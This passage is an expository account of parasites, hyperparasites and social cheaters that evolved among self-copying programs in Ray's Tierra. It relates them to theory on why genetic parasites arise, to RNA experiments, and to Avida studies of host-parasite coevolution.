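| 2 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.2 |

Powers below 1 favour small programs and powers above 1 favour large ones. Ray called a power of 1 "size neutral". The column for 45 instructions also applies to the parasite, which executes the same ten instructions per cell copied in its host's copying loop.

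When the setting favoured small programs, they shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions, in some runs within 300 million executed instructions. The smallest executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. When the setting favoured large programs, they usually grew to the upper hundreds of instructions and stopped there, but in one run they passed 23,000.

Under the neutral setting, programs stayed near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. These runs differed in both the slicer setting and the search limit, which was 10,000 cells and makes room for long programs.

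Programs could also exploit the neutral setting, because the system measures a program by the block it occupies, not the code inside it. After 15 billion instructions in one run, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that doubled its calculated size before requesting memory. It received a block of 72 cells and twice the processor time. To avoid copying the 36 extra cells, it had evolved a loop that counted down by two for every instruction copied. The extra counting took some time, but much less than the program gained.

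Ray studied host-parasite relations in detail only in populations where the setting favoured small programs. He reports that these populations generally contained many parasites, as expected when a program gains by leaving out its longest part.

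## How Tierra's programs came to exploit one another

Tierra saved new programs to disk as they appeared, so Ray could take one out of a run, read its code and test it against others. He called each distinct sequence of instructions a genotype and named it by its length and three letters, counting up from aaa. The ancestor is 0080aaa, its first mutant is 0080aab, and the first program of 45 instructions is 0045aaa.

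Program lengths change in Tierra because each program measures itself before copying, and an error in the measurement gives the offspring a different length from its parent. A flipped bit cannot change a program's length by itself, because it only turns one instruction into another.

### The parasite 0045aaa

The ancestor marks the start of its copy procedure with the template 1100, in cells 40 to 43, and the end of its whole program with 1110, in cells 75 to 78. An error that flips the lowest bit of the instruction in cell 42 turns a NOP-0 into a NOP-1, so that cells 40 to 43 also read 1110.

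The altered program still has 80 instructions, but it now measures itself wrongly. It searches forwards for 1110 and finds it in cells 40 to 43, long before its real end. The search returns 44, and the program adds 1 for the spare cell to get a length of 45. It then requests 45 cells and copies only instructions 0 to 44. The offspring, 0045aaa, has the code for measuring itself, requesting memory, calling a copy procedure and dividing, but no copy procedure.

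The ancestor's listing implies that the altered parent must itself run a neighbour's copy procedure to produce its first short offspring, a step that Ray does not mention. The parent has lost its only 1100 template, so its CALL cannot find its own copy procedure, although the copying loop is still intact a few cells further on. Any of the 20 possible bit flips in cells 40 to 43 would make a program depend on its neighbours in this way, but only the flip in cell 42 also shortens the offspring to 45 cells.

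The early appearance of parasites fits Ray's settings. A full soup produces about 900 births per million instructions, and a copying error changes this bit in one birth out of 5,000 to 12,500. Background bit flips change it in one of the soup's roughly 375 adults about once every 8 million instructions. At these combined rates, the mutant should appear once every 3 to 5 million instructions.

Suppose that an ancestor occupies cells 1,000 to 1,079, 0045aaa occupies the next 45 cells, and no other program is close by. The parasite's instruction pointer then takes this route:

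```
cells            what the parasite's processor does
1,080-1,106      measures the parasite: start 1,080, length 45
1,107            MAL: gets a free block, say from cell 6,000
1,108            CALL: looks for 1100, finds it in cells 1,040-1,043
1,044-1,074      runs the ancestor's copy procedure, which copies
                 45 instructions from 1,080 onwards to 6,000 onwards
1,113            DIVIDE: the copy gets its own instruction pointer
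1,114            jumps back to request another block
```

The copy procedure copies whatever the calling processor's registers point to, so it copies the parasite when the parasite calls it. The return address is on the parasite's own stack, so RET sends the pointer back into the parasite. The ancestor can run the same loop at the same time without interference, because the loop keeps its addresses and counter in registers, not in memory. With a search limit of 200 to 400 cells, the parasite's CALL reaches past two to five programs of the ancestor's size on either side.

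The parasite's advantage is that it has less to copy. An exact count of the instructions executed, made from the ancestor's listing (arithmetic), gives:

```
first copy        =  10 × length + 39
each later copy   =  10 × length + 13
```

For the ancestor's 80 instructions, these formulas give 839 and 813, the same figures Ray's simulator recorded. For the parasite's 45 instructions, they give 489 and 463. So if every program gets the same slice of time, the parasite can make about 175 copies while the ancestor makes 100. It has this advantage only while hosts are within reach. In Ray's trials, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in turn.

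### Resistance, and a parasite that overcame it

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite 0045aaa. When Ray put one parasite into a soup between two individuals of 0079aab, it reproduced a little at first and then quickly died out. In the same trial with two ancestors, the parasite and its hosts coexisted indefinitely. In freely evolving soups, 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods, during which new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

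Ray does not explain how 0079aab resists, but his trials make two explanations unlikely. The parasite 0045aaa reproduced at first, and the only copy procedures in that soup belonged to 0079aab, so the parasite's calls must have succeeded at least some of the time. That makes it unlikely that 0079aab resists in the most obvious way, by changing the template in front of its copy procedure so that the parasite's CALL finds nothing. Greater speed is also an unlikely explanation, because when Ray put a 79-instruction program and an 80-instruction one together without parasites, neither displaced the other.

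A parasite of 51 instructions, 0051aao, could live on 0079aab, and the two settled into a stable cycle. 0051aao descends directly from 0045aaa and differs only in having seven new instructions in place of instruction 39. Ray also tested the fourteen earlier 51-instruction genotypes, 0051aaa to 0051aan, and none of them could invade, so the extra length alone is not enough.

The position of the new code is odd because instruction 39 comes just after the jump that closes the reproduction loop, and the pointer never reaches it as long as that jump works. The parasite's CALL and its template are unchanged. The insertion may begin with a NOP, which would lengthen the template of the jump before it and make that jump fail or lead somewhere else. Ray says only that 0051aao "has evolved some way to circumvent the immunity".

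Ray did not know where the seven instructions came from. Bit flips cannot insert code, so the parasites may be the source. They copy inaccurately, and according to Ray they move pieces of code from one program to another. Once a soup contained such parasites, it went on evolving even without random bit flips or processor errors. Ray had not worked out the mechanism but suspected that this happens because parasites use live, dead and half-finished code alike. For example, a parasite may be running a dead program's copy procedure when another program is allocated that memory and starts overwriting it. To study populations without evolution, Ray had to switch off mutation and also require every offspring to match its parent.

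### The hyperparasite 0080gai

The program 0080gai is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. The letters in its name indicate that it was the 4,065th genotype of that length, so it appeared long after the first mutants.

Ray traces 0080gai's capture of parasites' processors to two changes from the ancestor. The ancestor's copy procedure ends with RET, whereas 0080gai's ends with a jump to 0080gai's own main part. The program also measures itself again after every copy instead of only once.

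Neither change matters much when 0080gai's own processor runs the code. The jump leads to the same place as RET would have done, and the new measurement gives the same values as the old one. The effect is different if the processor belongs to a parasite. Suppose that 0045aaa occupies cells 1,955 to 1,999 and 0080gai the next 80, and that 0080gai's parts are still in the same places as the ancestor's:

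1. The parasite measures itself, requests a block of 45 cells and calls. The nearest 1100 template is in 0080gai, so the pointer goes there.
2. The loop copies the parasite's 45 instructions, because the registers still hold the parasite's address and length.
3. The pointer jumps to 0080gai's DIVIDE, and the copy of the parasite becomes a program of its own. The return address stays on the stack, and nothing uses it.
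4. The pointer continues to 0080gai's first cells and runs the measuring code there. The templates it finds are those of 0080gai, so the registers now hold 2,000 and 80.
5. The parasite's processor requests 80 cells, copies 0080gai into them, divides and returns to step 4.

On this reading of Ray's flow chart, each captured parasite leaves one offspring and then produces only hyperparasites. If every host within reach is a hyperparasite, the number of parasites cannot grow, and it falls whenever a parasite dies before reproducing. Ray reports that hyperparasites drive parasites to extinction.

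Core War's vampires also captured their opponents' processes, but they first had to write jump instructions into the core. A hyperparasite cannot write into other programs and doesn't need to, because the parasite's own CALL sends its instruction pointer into the hyperparasite's code.

A lineage could reach this design by small steps. The ancestor closes its reproduction loop with a jump whose template is 0010. Flipping the lowest bit of cell 37 changes the template to 0000, which sends the jump to the program's beginning, so the program measures itself before every copy. This takes about 3 per cent more instructions but is otherwise harmless. Flipping the lowest bit of cell 55 makes the copying loop's exit jump lead to the DIVIDE after the CALL. That flip alone would be fatal, because the jump skips the instructions that restore the registers, and the program would next request a block of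 zero cells. It is harmless in a program that already measures itself before every copy.

In theory, the two flips together should therefore be enough to produce a hyperparasite. The result would also be slightly faster than the program with only the first flip, because skipping RET saves a few instructions per copy whether or not there are parasites. Ray does not say in which order the 19 differences arose or what the others do.

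### Programs that copy only in groups

Once the parasites were gone, the soup consisted largely of closely related programs, and a new kind of program, which Ray named social hyperparasites, came to dominate it. His example, 0061acg, has 61 instructions and can reproduce only when a similar program lies directly in front of it in memory.

Like 0080gai, it jumps back to measure itself after each copy, but the template for this jump is at the end of the program instead of the beginning. Suppose one such program, A, occupies cells 1,000 to 1,060 and another, B, occupies cells 1,061 to 1,121. When B finishes a copy, it searches backwards for the template. B's own end lies ahead of the pointer, so the search leaves B and finds the template in the last cells of A. The pointer continues from there, runs off the end of A, enters B at cell 1,061 and measures B. If the cells in front of B held something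 else, the jump would fail.

Ray describes this as cooperation, although A loses nothing by it and only has to be present while B's processor does all the work. Uniformity matters because almost any neighbour in a soup of near-identical programs has the right pattern in the right place.

Ray thinks that selection favoured the arrangement because it allowed programs to become shorter. The 61-instruction programs are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three cells instead of four. If they kept all twelve of the ancestor's templates, this would account for 12 of the 19 instructions saved. But three cells allow only eight patterns, or four complementary pairs, and the ancestor used six pairs. Some patterns therefore have to serve two purposes, and jumping through a neighbour's end makes this easier.

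A much shorter program could exploit these groups. The cheater 0027aab has 27 instructions and works when it lies between two members of a group, A and B. B's backward search then finds the template in the cheater instead of in A. B's pointer runs the cheater's measuring code, which loads the cheater's address and length into the registers of B's processor. The cheater's code then sends the pointer into B, to a point after B's own measuring code. B's processor requests 27 cells, copies the cheater into them, then jumps back and passes through the cheater again.

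Ray calls such cheaters hyper-hyper-parasites. They use another program's copy procedure, as 0045aaa uses the ancestor's, and its processor time, as 0080gai uses 0045aaa's. They can't copy themselves alone, so they are parasites by the definition used for 0045aaa.

### Other ways to copy

In one run, programs evolved that had no template at their end. They calculated their length by subtracting the address of their beginning from that of a template in their middle, then doubling the result with the instruction that shifts bits to the left. A program of 60 instructions with its second template 30 cells from the start would get 30, then 60. Ray considered this a case of new meaning arising in the system. Whether a template marks the middle or the end of a program depends only on what the program does with the address it finds.

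Ray also built a pair of programs that depended on each other by cutting the ancestor in two and giving each part the code for measuring itself. The 46-instruction part had the reproduction loop but no copy procedure, and the 64-instruction part had the copy procedure but no reproduction loop. Neither reproduced alone, but together they formed a stable population, because each part's jumps led to the missing code in the other. Ray did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved on their own.

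When the slicer favoured small programs, they shortened their copying loops as well as their total length. The smallest self-replicator that Ray found, 0022abn, uses this loop:

```
12   NOP-0      top of the loop
13   MOV        copies one instruction
14   DEC cx     one fewer left to copy
15   IF cx = 0  if none are left, carry on to the next cell; if not, skip it
16   RET        leaves the loop
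17   INC ax     next cell to write to
18   INC bx     next cell to read from
19   JMPB       jumps back to the top
20   NOP-1      the template for this jump
```

One pass through the loop takes six instructions, compared with the ancestor's ten, because a single RET at the end replaces the ancestor's jump and the four NOPs of its template. Before the loop starts, the program stores the address of its own beginning on the stack, so RET sends the instruction pointer there.

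The NOP-1 in cell 20 also marks the program's end. Five of the 22 instructions are NOPs, compared with 48 of the ancestor's 80. DIVIDE is near the beginning, in cell 3. It fails on the first pass because there is no copy to release, and on each later pass it releases the copy that the loop has just finished. The old parasite 0045aaa could not live on this program because it has no run of four NOPs for the parasite's CALL to match.

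In the 15-billion-instruction run, Ray found a more elaborate loop in 72etq, the 36-instruction program that claimed a block of 72 cells. In a copying loop, testing whether the counter has reached zero and jumping back to the top are overhead. Programmers reduce this overhead by "unrolling" the loop, which means writing out the useful work several times within one pass. The loop in 72etq copies three instructions per pass.

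The program's counter starts at 72, but the program has only 36 instructions to copy. It copies three on each pass through its loop, so the counter has to fall by six each time. Five instructions in the loop each lower the counter by one. A sixth flips its lowest bit, which lowers an odd number by one and raises an even number by one. The counter is even at the start of each pass and odd after the five subtractions, so the flip always lowers it. The first pass takes the counter from 72 to 67 and then to 66, and the second takes it to 61 and then to 60. After twelve passes the counter is at zero and the program has copied all 36 instructions.

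| Program | Executed per pass | Copied per pass | Executed per instruction copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0080aaa (ancestor) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0022abn | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 72etq | 18 | 3 | 6 |

The extra counting takes up three of the 18 instructions. Without it, the loop would execute five instructions for each one copied instead of six. Ray puts the effective figure at three, allowing for the doubled processor time. Another of the 18 is a leftover jump that has no use. Ray wrote that evolution had found a technique human programmers use, but implemented it in a style "that no human would use (unless perhaps very intoxicated)". The loop works only with all its parts, and Ray did not examine the run in enough detail to find the steps that led to it.

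### The scale of the runs

Ray (1992) notes in *Evolution and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a draft he circulated electronically, that there are 32^80, or about 10^120, possible 80-instruction programs. Nobody knows how many of them can copy themselves. In several days of running, the simulator collected 29,275 genotypes of 305 different lengths, from 34 to 23,134 instructions. A quarter of the genotypes had 80 instructions.

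Ray describes all of these genotypes as self-replicating, but the collection probably includes many parasites. To get a name, a program only had to reproduce twice and leave at least one exact copy, which a parasite can do when hosts are nearby. The collection contains 191 genotypes of 45 instructions, the most of any length below 78.

Most new program lengths never became common. A run of 526 million instructions produced programs of 366 different lengths, 93 of which reached a population of at least five. A run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 lengths, 367 of which reached that size.

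The development from parasites to cheaters took about a billion instructions, according to Ray. The larger computers he used for long runs executed about a million Tierra instructions a minute, so this would have taken them roughly 17 hours. He doesn't report how many runs went through the whole sequence. Some of the programs he describes must come from outside the collection of 29,275 genotypes. That collection has no genotypes of 22 or 27 instructions and only one of 61, but the letters in the name 0061acg mark that program as the 59th genotype of its length.

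## Why parasites keep appearing and why hosts survive them

Parasites usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million executed instructions, and they kept reappearing in soups where resistant hosts dominated. They appeared early partly because of Tierra's language, in which a single flipped bit turned the ancestor into the parent of the parasite 0045aaa. But parasites also arise in systems with nothing like Tierra's language, including RNA molecules in test tubes, so part of the explanation must be more general.

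### The advantage of losing the copying code

If a self-replicator's copying code also works on other programs, a program that loses its own copying code can still reproduce, and it has less to copy. This is why the Tierra parasite 0045aaa outpaces the ancestor when hosts are nearby and every program gets the same slice of processor time. Copying code is also easier to lose than to gain, because a single error can disable it but no single error can create it.

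Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that for this reason a population of replicators cannot stay free of parasites. They consider an abstract replicator, such as an early RNA molecule, with two kinds of information. One part holds the instructions for making a replicase, the agent that does the copying. The other is a recognition signal, which tells a replicase that it may copy the molecule. The argument runs as follows:

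1. The two parts lie at least partly in different places, so a copying error can delete some of the replicase instructions and leave the signal intact.
2. Other molecules' replicases still copy the shortened molecule. Because it is shorter, it takes less time and material, so it spreads.
3. A replicator would be safe only if its recognition signal covered all of its replicase instructions, because any deletion would then destroy the signal too.
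4. Such complete protection costs something and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. A variant with a smaller signal copies itself more cheaply and replaces the protected form, and the population is open to parasites again.

The argument assumes that resources are limited, copying errors never stop, replicases copy any molecule with the right signal, and the signal can still work after small changes. Parasitism is even easier in Tierra because the copy procedure does not check for a signal.

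Koonin and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to defences. In their equations, a defence of strength e slows the parasite's copying by a factor of 1 + e and the host's own copying by a factor of 1 + αe, where α is the cost of the defence. If hosts and parasites die at the same rate, the defence keeps parasites out only when

```
(1 + e) / (1 + αe)  >  q
```

where q is the parasite's advantage in speed. For lengths of 80 and 45 instructions, q is 80/45, or 1.78. If α is 0.1, e must be at least 0.95, which nearly halves the parasite's speed and slows the host by about 9 per cent. Once the parasites have gone, a host without the defence copies itself faster than the others and takes over, and parasites can then return. If α is above 0.56, no defence is strong enough, because the left side can never exceed 1/α.

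Iranzo, Puigbò and colleagues (2016), in *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites*, had already asked whether parasites are intrinsic to cellular life. Their answer, as Koonin and colleagues summarize it, rests on a different drawback. Microbes take up genes from one another, which helps them replace damaged ones, and a defence that shuts out parasites also shuts out useful genes.

In a report published with the 2017 article, the reviewer Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary argument but rejected its physics. The submitted version had attributed the disadvantage of defence to Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Van Nimwegen replied that replicators use energy all the time and that there is no evidence that evolution minimizes this use. The revised version kept the principle but changed "thermodynamic" to "evolutionary" in the title. The instability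 argument holds with or without the principle, because it requires only that defence carry some disadvantage.

Van Nimwegen also saw two loopholes. First, working recognition signals might differ so much that no small change leads from a protected form to one that needs fewer resources. Second, well-defended hosts might live alongside poorly defended mutants that carry the parasites, so the defence never becomes useless. This would keep some hosts protected but would not rid the population of parasites. Koonin's group saw no evidence that such a system was plausible, but said they were not claiming a mathematical proof.

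### Why parasites do not use up their hosts

Parasites copy themselves faster than their hosts, but only when a host lies within their search limit. Without this constraint, they would replace their hosts and then die out for lack of copying code. Ray describes how, when no host is in range, a parasite's calls fail, the errors move it up the reaper's queue, and it dies. Hosts then have more room and recover. Ecologists call this density dependence, because the parasites' success depends on how common the hosts are.

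A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that N hosts lie at random positions in a soup of 60,000 cells, and that a parasite's search reaches 300 cells in each direction. The search covers 600 cells, which contain 600N/60,000 hosts on average. The chance that at least one host is in reach is

```
chance  =  1 − exp(−600N / 60,000)
```

| Hosts in the soup | Chance of a host in reach |
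|---|---|
| 375 | 98% |
| 200 | 86% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |

A parasite that copies itself 1.76 times as fast as its hosts outgrows them only if it finds a host more than 57 per cent of the time. On these figures, that requires about 84 hosts. The parasites' share of the population grows when there are more hosts than that and shrinks when there are fewer.

These numbers are only an illustration, because hosts don't settle at random, dead hosts leave behind code that parasites can still use, and parasites whose calls fail die early. The result also depends heavily on the search limit. With a limit of 10,000 cells, which Ray used in his longest runs, the same formula gives a parasite a 96 per cent chance of finding a host when there are only ten, so parasites would stop spreading only when the hosts had nearly disappeared.

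### Two equations and their cycles

Ray compared the rise and fall of his hosts and parasites to the Lotka-Volterra cycles of predators and prey, named after the two mathematicians who described them in the 1920s. With H hosts and P parasites, the equations are:

```
change in H  =  a × H  −  b × H × P
change in P  =  c × H × P  −  d × P
```

Hosts multiply at rate a, and their numbers fall in proportion to their encounters with parasites, with constant b. Parasites multiply in proportion to the same encounters, with constant c, and die at rate d. If a and d are 1 and b and c are 0.01, parasites increase when there are more than 100 hosts, and hosts increase when there are fewer than 100 parasites.

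If there are 200 hosts and 100 parasites at the start, the parasites multiply, and the hosts decline once there are more than 100 parasites. When fewer than 100 hosts remain, the parasites decline too. Once there are fewer than 100 parasites, the hosts recover, and when there are more than 100 hosts, the parasites multiply again. The parasites always peak after the hosts. For small swings, one cycle takes 2π/√(ad), or about 6.3 units of time, long enough for hosts without parasites to double about nine times.

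These equations ignore the limit on memory and treat the numbers as continuous. In a real soup, a swing that takes the parasites below one individual ends the cycle for good. Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, examined a model in which hosts and parasites compete for the same limited resources. Without defences, and with the same death rate d for both, it becomes:

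```
change in H  =  H × (H × F − d)
change in P  =  P × (q × H × F − d)
F            =  1 − (H + P/q) / K
```

F is the fraction of resources still free, and K is the capacity of the environment. The host's growth term contains H twice because the model describes molecules, and one host has to meet another to copy it.

The host population holds steady when H × F equals d, and the parasite population holds steady when it equals d/q. If q is greater than 1, both conditions cannot hold at once, so the parasites still increase when the hosts are only replacing themselves, and the whole population collapses. With defences and different death rates, the parasites can die out instead. Lasting coexistence would require the rates to match exactly.

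Berezovskaya and her colleagues then removed F from the parasite's equation, to describe a parasite that takes its building materials from the host instead of the environment. The number of hosts at which the parasites break even now depends only on the parasites' death rate, their speed and the hosts' defences. Suppose that K is 100 and the hosts' death rate is 9. Hosts on their own die out if there are fewer than 10 of them, and otherwise level off at 90. What the parasites do depends on their break-even number:

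- Above 90, they die out.
- Between 30 and 90, they settle into a steady balance with the hosts.
- Somewhat below 30, the two populations cycle indefinitely.
- Much lower than that, both die out.

When hosts and parasites die at the same rate and hosts have no defences, the break-even number is 9/q, which always leads to collapse. In this model, hosts and parasites can therefore coexist only if the hosts have defences or the parasites die sooner.

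Tierra's parasites do die sooner when hosts are scarce. But these equations exaggerate the danger to Tierra's hosts, because a host can copy itself without a partner. Every run starts with a single ancestor, so one surviving host could in principle refill the soup.

### Ray's experiments without mutation

Ray turned mutation off, filled soups with saved programs and tracked their numbers. In one series, he paired a 79-instruction host with one longer host at a time, without parasites. The slicer setting favoured small programs.

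| Length of the other host | What happened |
|---|---|
| 80 or 81 | the two populations repeated the same small cycle |
| 82 | a stable cycle for about 4 million instructions, then irregular swings that favoured neither |
| 89 (an inefficient copier) | died out in under 1 million instructions |
| 90 | irregular swings that favoured the 79-instruction host |
| 93 | died out after about 6 million instructions |

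With the ancestor's copying loop, a program of 93 instructions would need to execute about 17 per cent more instructions per copy than one of 79. That was enough to eliminate the longer program, but only slowly. The 89-instruction program was an exception because it executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal for its copies.

Ray then put hosts of 20 different lengths into one soup. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest were left. When he repeated the experiment with the parasite 0045aaa added, 15 host lengths and the parasite were left after a run of similar duration.

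Ray thought this might be what ecologists call a "keystone" effect, in which the presence of one species keeps others from crowding one another out. He did not explain how 0045aaa would do this. A parasite that uses whichever copy procedure is nearest doesn't obviously harm the most successful host more than the others. Ray describes only one run of each kind, in an environment that favoured short programs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the 15 might have disappeared in a longer run.

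A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, tested a related idea by adding hand-designed predators to Tierra. These predators needed processor time from their prey to survive and reproduce, and their numbers cycled with those of the prey. With mutation off, predators that attacked prey types in proportion to their numbers failed to preserve several competing types, but predators that took a disproportionate share of the most common type succeeded because they held back whichever prey was winning. These results support the idea that exploitation can preserve variety, but they do not explain Ray's result unless 0045aaa somehow did more damage to the most common hosts.

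### What location changes

The equations above assume that every parasite is equally likely to meet every host. In a population spread out in space, parasites can exhaust the hosts in one place while hosts elsewhere continue to multiply.

Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle in the 1970s as a way for early self-copying molecules to cooperate. In a hypercycle of three molecules, A helps to copy B, B helps to copy C, and C helps to copy A. *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023) recounts that this arrangement proved vulnerable. A parasite that receives help without giving any can destroy the cycle, as can a molecule that skips the next member and helps one further along.

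Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1991) simulated hypercycles on a grid where molecules interacted only with their neighbours. Cycles of five or more members formed rotating spiral waves, and in the long run all descendants came from the centre of a spiral. A parasite that arose in an arm therefore travelled outwards with the wave and left no lasting descendants. A well-stirred population has no spirals, so it lacks this protection.

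Spirov also describes more recent experiments with Stringmol, a system in which short programs copy other programs but never themselves. In early versions without space, fast-copying parasites soon drove everything extinct. On a grid, many populations still died early, but those that survived long enough formed waves of replicators and parasites. Some replicators then evolved slower copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage, and a way to tell copies of themselves from parasites. Once these defences had made parasites rare, the replicators lost the defences, as Koonin and his colleagues predict, and became shorter. New parasites then appeared, descended from mutated replicators rather than from older lines of parasites.

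Tierra is only partly spatial. A parasite can use only hosts within its search limit, but its offspring go to whatever block of memory is free, which may be far away. Parasites can therefore reach new groups of hosts more easily than on a grid where offspring stay next to their parents.

### RNA in test tubes

Starting in the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues took the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria and copied it in test tubes, using the virus's copying enzyme. Over many rounds the molecules became shorter. According to Koonin and colleagues, the end products contained little more than the signals the enzyme needs to recognize them. Viroids, small RNA molecules that cause disease in plants, are similar in that they code for no proteins and depend entirely on the plant for copying.

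Spiegelman's molecules and Tierra's parasites both lost code because shorter sequences take less time to copy. But Spiegelman's group supplied the enzyme that copied the molecules, so the molecules did not need to encode it. The experiment had no host that could die out, so it cannot show how hosts and parasites coexist.

In more recent experiments the RNA encodes the copying enzyme, so there are hosts as well as parasites. Spirov concludes that parasitic molecules appear almost at once here too, and that dividing the mixture into compartments is an effective way to keep the whole system from dying out. He also reports that some systems developed into networks of cooperating replicators and their parasites, in which parasites created opportunities for new replicators. These results agree with the simulations, which is good evidence that the appearance of parasites doesn't depend on how a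 programmer designed a machine language.

### Populations that get rid of their parasites

Parasites don't always persist. In Tierra, hyperparasites eliminated the parasites they captured, using a defence that took few resources and gained them the parasites' processor time. But cheaters such as 0027aab later exploited a different weakness. The instability argument is therefore a more convincing reason to expect some kind of parasite to appear than to expect a particular kind to last.

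Some bacteria that have very small genomes and live as parasites or partners of other organisms also seem to have no genetic parasites. Koonin and colleagues think these bacteria lost their genetic parasites as their genomes shrank.

The clearest counterexample is a simulation of protocells, simple compartments that contain loose genes. In *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, a quarter of the gene copies were parasites at the start, and they copied themselves up to 50 per cent faster than the useful genes. They had practically disappeared after about 16 generations, and parasites and useful genes did not coexist in any settings tried. When a protocell divides, chance gives some daughters fewer parasites than others. Those daughters grow faster, so selection among cells removes the parasites even though they outcompete useful genes within each cell.

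Other assumptions produce the opposite result. In *Chasing the Origin of Viruses*, parasites use up all the resources in the compartments unless genes can move between them, which lets replicators reach new compartments before parasites arise in the old ones. The researchers deliberately chose settings under which isolated compartments would fail, to test whether genes that promote such movement could rescue them.

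## Avida: what parasites do to the evolution of their hosts

Ray compared hosts with and without parasites only once, and without mutation. Avida lets researchers repeat such a comparison fifty times while the hosts evolve. Researchers had to add the parasites because Avida's basic rules don't allow the kind that appeared in Tierra.

### Private memory and paid tasks

Avida keeps its programs on a grid, with at most one in each cell. Every program has its own memory and simulated processor, and by default it cannot read, change or execute another program's code. A parasite like 0045aaa would find no copy procedure in its own 45 instructions and leave no offspring.

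Avida doesn't need a reaper either, because a new program usually replaces whatever is in a cell chosen at random from its parent's cell and the eight around it.

A program's share of processor time depends on its length and on the logic tasks it performs. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used nine tasks, each of which turns one or two strings of 32 bits into another string. Programs build them all from NAND, which gives 0 only if both input bits are 1. The hardest task, EQU ("equals"), gives 1 wherever the two input bits are the same. It takes at least five NANDs, for example these:

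```
1   m    =  A NAND B
2   p    =  A NAND m
3   q    =  B NAND m
4   XOR  =  p NAND q
5   EQU  =  XOR NAND XOR
```

If A is 1 and B is 0, the five results are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so EQU correctly gives 0. The smallest number of NANDs that a task requires serves as the measure of its complexity:

| Tasks | Fewest NANDs | Factor by which processor time grew (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
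| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The factors multiply, so a program that performs NOT and AND gets eight times the processor time of an equally long program that performs neither, and one that performs all nine tasks gets 2^25, or about 34 million, times as much. A program gets each factor only once, and only if all 32 bits are correct.

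### Complex tasks built on simpler ones

Lenski's group started every run with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but performed no tasks. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were filler. Errors could replace, insert or delete instructions, so programs could grow. A run lasted 100,000 updates, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. An update is the time in which the average program executes 30 instructions.

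Programs that performed EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. These populations even produced more distinct programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and copied themselves faster.

No particular simpler task was essential for EQU to evolve. The researchers also ran ten populations under each of 36 regimes that gave no reward for one or two of the eight simpler tasks. EQU evolved at least once under every regime, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

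Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent that led to the final dominant program in one successful population. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in that line. They replaced each of the 60 instructions in the first EQU program with a blank, one at a time, and found that EQU depended on 35 of them, 22 of which also served simpler tasks. The change just before EQU had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. In two of the other 22 successful populations, EQU also depended on a change that was harmful when it first appeared.

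The group anticipated the objection that it had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler tasks. It answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and the control that rewarded only EQU supports that answer. But because the graded rewards led towards EQU, the experiment doesn't show whether anything else can push programs towards harder tasks.

### Parasites that the researchers designed

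Luis Zaman, then a graduate student at Michigan State University, added parasites to Avida as a separate class of program. A parasite has its own instruction pointer and its own code, including the instructions that copy it, but receives no processor time of its own. It runs inside a host on part of the host's time. In Tierra, by contrast, the parasite 0045aaa had its own processor time and ran its host's code.

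When a parasite has copied itself, its offspring tries to enter another host. It succeeds if that host contains no parasite and performs at least one of the same tasks as the offspring, even if their code for the task is quite different. The rule loosely imitates a virus that enters a cell through a channel the cell uses to take in food, since a host gets its resources by performing tasks.

Researchers designed this route of infection, and evolution in Avida cannot alter it. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) states that hosts cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into hosts. The set of tasks that each program performs does evolve, and this changes which parasites can infect which hosts. Avida therefore provides no evidence that parasites arise without a designer. Its experiments concern what happens to hosts once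 parasites exist.

### Hosts with and without parasites

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the graded rewards. Each of the nine tasks gave access to the same resource, and a host needed to perform only one to reproduce. Harder tasks earned no extra reward and could slow a program down.

Each run lasted 500,000 updates and began with a single host that performed only NOT, in a well-mixed population with room for 14,400. In 50 runs the hosts evolved alone. In another 50 the researchers added 400 parasites after 2,000 updates. These parasites also performed only NOT, and each took 80 per cent of its host's processor time. They started with a generation time of 23 updates, compared with 63 for the hosts.

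EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of those without. The complexity of the hardest task each host performed, averaged over the population, also rose much faster and reached much higher levels with parasites, even though the parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs.

Complexity also rose a little without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain this with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's example of a drunkard who staggers at random between a pub wall and a gutter, and ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other direction. Similarly, a host that loses NOT and gains no other task cannot reproduce, so random changes can only lead to tasks at least as complex as NOT.

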